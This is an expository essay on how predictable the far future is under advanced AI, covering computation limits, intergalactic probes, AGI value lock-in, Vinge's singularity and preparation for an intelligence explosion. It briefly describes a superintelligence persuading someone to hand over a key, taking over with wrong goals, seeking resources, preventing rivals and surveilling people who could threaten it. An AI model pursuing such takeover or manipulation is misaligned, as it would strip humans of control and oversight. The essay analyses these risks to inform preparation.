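Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the most that a kilogram of matter could compute by any method. As *Molecular Electronics* explains, an operation moves a bit from one distinguishable state to another, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly a physical system can do this. The maximum is 2E/πħ operations a second, where E is the system's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If all the kilogram's mass is counted as energy (E = mc²), the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", which he compares to a small piece of the Big Bang, would fit the kilogram into one litre, store about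 10³¹ bits and have a temperature of about a billion degrees.

| Limit | Maximum or minimum | Present hardware | Room for improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of a signal | 300,000 km/s | 200,000 km/s in fibre | 1.5 times |
| Speed of a spacecraft | 300,000 km/s | 192 km/s (Parker Solar Probe) | 1,600 times |
| Energy to erase a bit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 60,000 times |
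| Operations per second per kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | about 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10³⁵ times |

The operations Lloyd counts are simpler than the chip's, but a factor of a few thousand hardly matters in a gap this wide. If hardware speed doubled every two years, closing the gap would take nearly 240 years.

Even a limit this remote rules some things out. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same reasoning to everything that has happened since the Big Bang. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) gives his totals as at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. A 512-bit secret key has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values, so a computer made of the entire universe could not have tried them all one by one. But a superintelligence might find a flaw in the cipher or persuade someone to hand over the key, and Lloyd's limit can't be used to estimate how likely either is.

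The range that remains is far too wide for most purposes. Kurzweil's lower estimate is that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second. On that estimate, we can predict with great confidence that a kilogram of future hardware will do no more computation than 5 × 10³⁴ brains, but that is too loose a limit to plan an economy around.

### How far a civilisation could spread

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, used known physics to calculate how quickly a civilisation could set out for other galaxies. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task anyone can perform. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram and build oak trees out of soil, air and sunlight, so Armstrong and Sandberg thought it reasonable to suppose that a 30-gram machine, including its AI, could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself.

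The energy would come from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, made from the planet Mercury. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of the power goes to launching material into space. Machines there take five years to turn it into more collectors, which send back more power. If half of the planet's material is usable, this loop dismantles Mercury in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

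Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire the probes, which carry fuel only for braking. At the two lower speeds, Armstrong and Sandberg assume two probes per galaxy. At 99% of light speed, hitting a speck of dust could destroy a probe, so they assume 40 per galaxy. They also repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne self-copying machine, based on a cautious design from 1980.

| Speed as a share of light speed | Braking engine | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy, 30-gram machine | Time to collect the energy, 500-tonne machine |
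| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The times hold only if the swarm's whole output goes to the launch. The size of the machine has little effect on the result, since even 11,400 years is short compared with a journey of billions of years. The result depends much more on whether anyone can build a machine that copies itself reliably in an unfamiliar place, and on whether anyone would want to. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that the project is possible, and did not claim that it will happen.

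The upper limit on how far a civilisation can spread is more secure. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so the most distant galaxies we can see are already out of reach. Better engines could not add much to the reach of a probe that already travels at 99% of light speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 10 billion, though even this limit is uncertain by a factor of about two.

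The real extent could be far smaller. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a "light cage" model, in which a growing civilisation exhausts its resources and collapses within 8,000 years. Its settlers could get no further than 300 light years, even at almost the speed of light. The paper objects that self-copying probes would spread more aggressively than settlers, because they need raw materials but not places to live. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could travel more than 40 million times as far as the light cage allows.

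Astronomical observation provides some evidence about which is more likely. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies, but we have seen no such probes. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) finds a similar puzzle with slower probes, which gain a tenth of light speed by swinging past black holes. It concludes that either civilisations able to send probes to other stars are very rare or nobody can rebuild intelligent beings from stored data. If such civilisations are common, the lack of sightings counts against Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would expand at a large fraction of light speed, but if we are the first in a large region of space, it is no evidence about what our successors will do.

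### How the far future could become easier to predict

Some people think advanced AI could make parts of the far future more predictable. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

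They define lock-in in terms of prediction. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. They measure the uncertainty from the viewpoint of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Other definitions depend on whether anyone still has the power to change the feature, a test that is hard to apply to beings designed not to want the change.

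The argument begins with how institutions preserve their goals. Laws and scriptures record only a little of what their writers thought, and nobody can ask the writers about a new case. An AGI institution could store whole minds that understand its goals and start one up to rule on any unfamiliar question.

Digital copies also don't have to decay. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, independently of the others, and once a year the institution resets all the copies to the majority value.

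| Copies of each bit | Chance that most are wrong in a given year |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 21 | 3 in 10¹⁷ |
| 41 | 2 in 10³¹ |

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes could record the connections in a human brain. With 41 copies of each bit, the chance of even one lasting error in the record over a trillion years would be less than 1 in 5,000. A meteor strike could damage many copies at once, so they would have to be stored far apart.

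The institution also has to act on its goals without gradually changing them. This is harder, because an AI that works in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting systems to an earlier state, having several copies vote, and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If some argument reliably changed the systems' values, the institution could keep them from encountering it or, at the extreme, stop all philosophy or all technological progress.

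Finally, the institution must survive outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. An institution facing the same risk would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But AI needs no crops, could store enough energy to survive years of darkness after an asteroid impact, and could spread to other stars. If the institution also began with unchallenged military and economic power, it would have the resources to have an AI watch every person who might threaten it.

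Past regimes lacked these advantages, so Finnveden and colleagues don't treat the fall of every previous empire as strong evidence against lock-in. Rulers died, subordinates rebelled, neighbours invaded and new technology changed what people valued. It is unclear how much each of these mattered. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but Sandberg found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

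### Objections to lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues consider it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens, but they say the arguments robustly support only a probability of at least 20%. They are least sure that AI systems can be given stable goals. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this century may be the most important ever, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

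The argument also assumes that one power, or a group acting together, comes to dominate. If many powers keep competing, those that adapt may displace those that keep their original goals. Hanson has described how such variation and selection could continue as people colonise space. Settlers many light years apart could not consult one another, so they would stay alike only if their values were already stable when they left. A speaker on 80,000 Hours concludes that people may want to settle some things for all their descendants while everyone still lives on or near one planet.

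Even if lock-in is possible, people may not choose it. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society with a constant yearly chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, the chance that it has entered one is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. The argument assumes that permanent states exist and that the yearly chance doesn't fall as people learn to avoid them.

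Rapid change might also push people toward stability. If AI made wars and shifts of power come much faster, even leaders who planned only for their own lifetimes would have to build unusually durable institutions. Making those institutions last far longer might then take little extra effort.

Popper's argument against predicting history depends on the growth of knowledge. That source of surprise would disappear if an institution halted research, or if a civilisation had already discovered everything useful. If knowledge keeps growing, a discovery could still upset existing arrangements, or everyone who reflects for long enough might come to share the same values, whatever they began with.

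### Knowing that something will be fixed, but not what

Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 sets of values equally likely to prevail. If she learns that whichever one prevails will become permanent, each still has a 1 in 1,000 chance, so she can't predict the values of the year one million any better than before.

She does learn that if lock-in happens by the year 3000, anyone who knows which values are in force then will also know which are in force in the year one million. Her uncertainty is now all about the period before lock-in, which includes the arrival of superintelligence, the event Vinge said people could not see past. People living after lock-in might have a prediction horizon of millions of years for some questions, while ours would still be a few years.

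The forecaster can also predict a little about the institution without knowing its values. Whatever its goal, it would have instrumental reasons to keep spare copies of itself, gather resources and prevent the rise of rivals. But an institution that locked in a ban on certain weapons might do all of this and still leave art, religion and family life free to change in unforeseeable ways. Lock-in makes only the fixed features predictable, so she has to know which features are fixed and in what form.

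### Whether ignorance removes the reason to act

Bostrom argued in 1998 that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. To prefer one policy to another for its results, a person must think it would make good results more likely or better, and someone who knows nothing about the results can't think that.

This is a sound argument about what follows from total ignorance, but it doesn't show that we know anything about the future. Someone who accepted the absolute claim could also accept that trying to steer what comes after the singularity is pointless, and work only on problems that come before it. The argument is a problem mainly for people who call the future unknowable and also campaign to improve it.

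Vinge's milder claim doesn't have this consequence. Suppose a policy has a 52% chance of making the future better and a 48% chance of making it worse by the same amount. On average it achieves only 4% of what it would if it were certain to help, but with enough at stake that could still be worth a good deal of effort. But nobody has a track record that would let them tell 52% from 48%, so in practice people need policies they can be much more confident about, if there are any.

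One possible way to steer an unforeseen future is to choose policies that would help in most of the futures people can imagine. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour improving how people make decisions in general, partly because it would help with problems nobody has thought of. This is plausible because a government with good advice would probably handle a surprise better than one without. But better advice also makes a tyrant more effective, so its value depends on who gets it. And a person who knew nothing about the future could not judge whether a policy would help in most futures, so this approach works only when ignorance is partial.

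Another approach is to keep options open until people know more. Suppose only one of two policies would bring any benefit, and people have a 50% chance of picking it now. If waiting would raise that chance to 90% but reduce the benefit by a tenth, they would do better to wait, because they would get 81% of the full benefit on average instead of 50%. Waiting doesn't help, though, if no one will ever understand the choice better, or if the people who choose later care only about themselves.

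It makes sense to wait before launching space probes. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement that, at least for a time, nobody send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without wide approval. A radio signal sent one year after a probe had left at 99% of light speed would take 99 years to catch up with it, and would help only if the builders had designed the probe to obey. If the probe were travelling at 99.5% of light speed, the signal would take almost two centuries. Pausing for a century before launch would matter very little on journeys that take billions of years.

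Keeping options open can require making something permanent. Finnveden and colleagues note that people might need a lasting safeguard to stop anyone from ever locking in bad values. Similarly, a constitution might let voters change everything except the right to vote.

### Vinge's avalanche

In the 1993 essay, Vinge argued that competition makes the singularity unstoppable if it is possible at all, but he still thought effort could matter because "we are the initiators." Small things set off even the largest avalanche, he reasoned, so people are free to choose the initial conditions. He conceded that, as with avalanches, "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is."

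Vinge had hoped that improving human minds with computers, which he called intelligence amplification, would be clearly safer than building AI from scratch, since people would take part in the change. He ended up unsure. Amplifying a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and humans have a tendency toward rivalry, evolved over millions of years, that a newly designed mind might lack. He recommended the research mainly because it might give people more options.

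By 1998 Vinge was more confident about some other ways to nudge events. He wrote that scenarios can help people find the "safest strategies" even when they don't know which one will come true. He thought a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one. One of the few really deadly possibilities he described was a race between two states to build military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good, and each taking larger risks as the race neared its end. His reasons concern what frightened governments do before superintelligence arrives, so his doubts about predicting what happens afterward hardly affect them.

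The avalanche comparison supports this approach rather well. Ski patrols can't predict each block of snow's path, but they can set off small avalanches with explosives while nobody is on the slope. To do this, they need to know which way is downhill and where the people are. The comparison helps less if nobody knows which outcomes are "downhill", as may be the case with a superintelligence's values.

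### What people can prepare and what can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To show what this might be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People could not think ten times faster, so some of the preparation would have to be done before the acceleration began.

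They answer a sceptic who thinks that almost all of this preparation can wait. The sceptic argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over, so no other preparation will matter, while one with the right goals can solve the remaining problems better than we can. The sceptic concludes that people should work only on giving it the right goals.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for AI to solve. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better, and they see little point in detailed plans for nanotechnology, which will probably come late. But other problems may come before AI can solve them. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later. Treaties take years to negotiate. Elected leaders serve terms of several years, so the people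 in office when the change begins may still be there when it ends.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever builds it first. If the value a country gets from resources grows with their square root, a guaranteed 20% of the total is worth 0.45 on a scale where the total is worth 1, while a 20% chance of getting everything is worth only 0.2. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The deal also requires a way to hold the winner to its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very difficult.

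The sceptic can reply that this preparation depends on the kind of forecast that has often failed. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend slowing the fastest period of change, and suggest that speeding up AI research now might do this by leaving less room for a sudden jump later. Someone who expects the jump soon anyway would think the same policy loses time. If experts can't agree whether faster research makes the future safer, preparing early could easily do harm.

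That is a good reason to be wary of policies whose effect depends on timing. It applies less to commitments that take effect only after a specified event. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose agreeing in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also suggest rules on resources from space that would apply once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. Such rules can work without a forecast of the date, but they require honest measurement of a quantity that rises early enough to leave time to act.

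"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" concedes that most of the important developments may be ones nobody has imagined. In its thought experiment, which compresses the century after 1925 into a decade, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. In 1925 a government could have set up a council to respond quickly to new weapons, and trained its members to understand physicists. It could not have written rules for enriching uranium, because nobody yet knew of a reason to enrich it.
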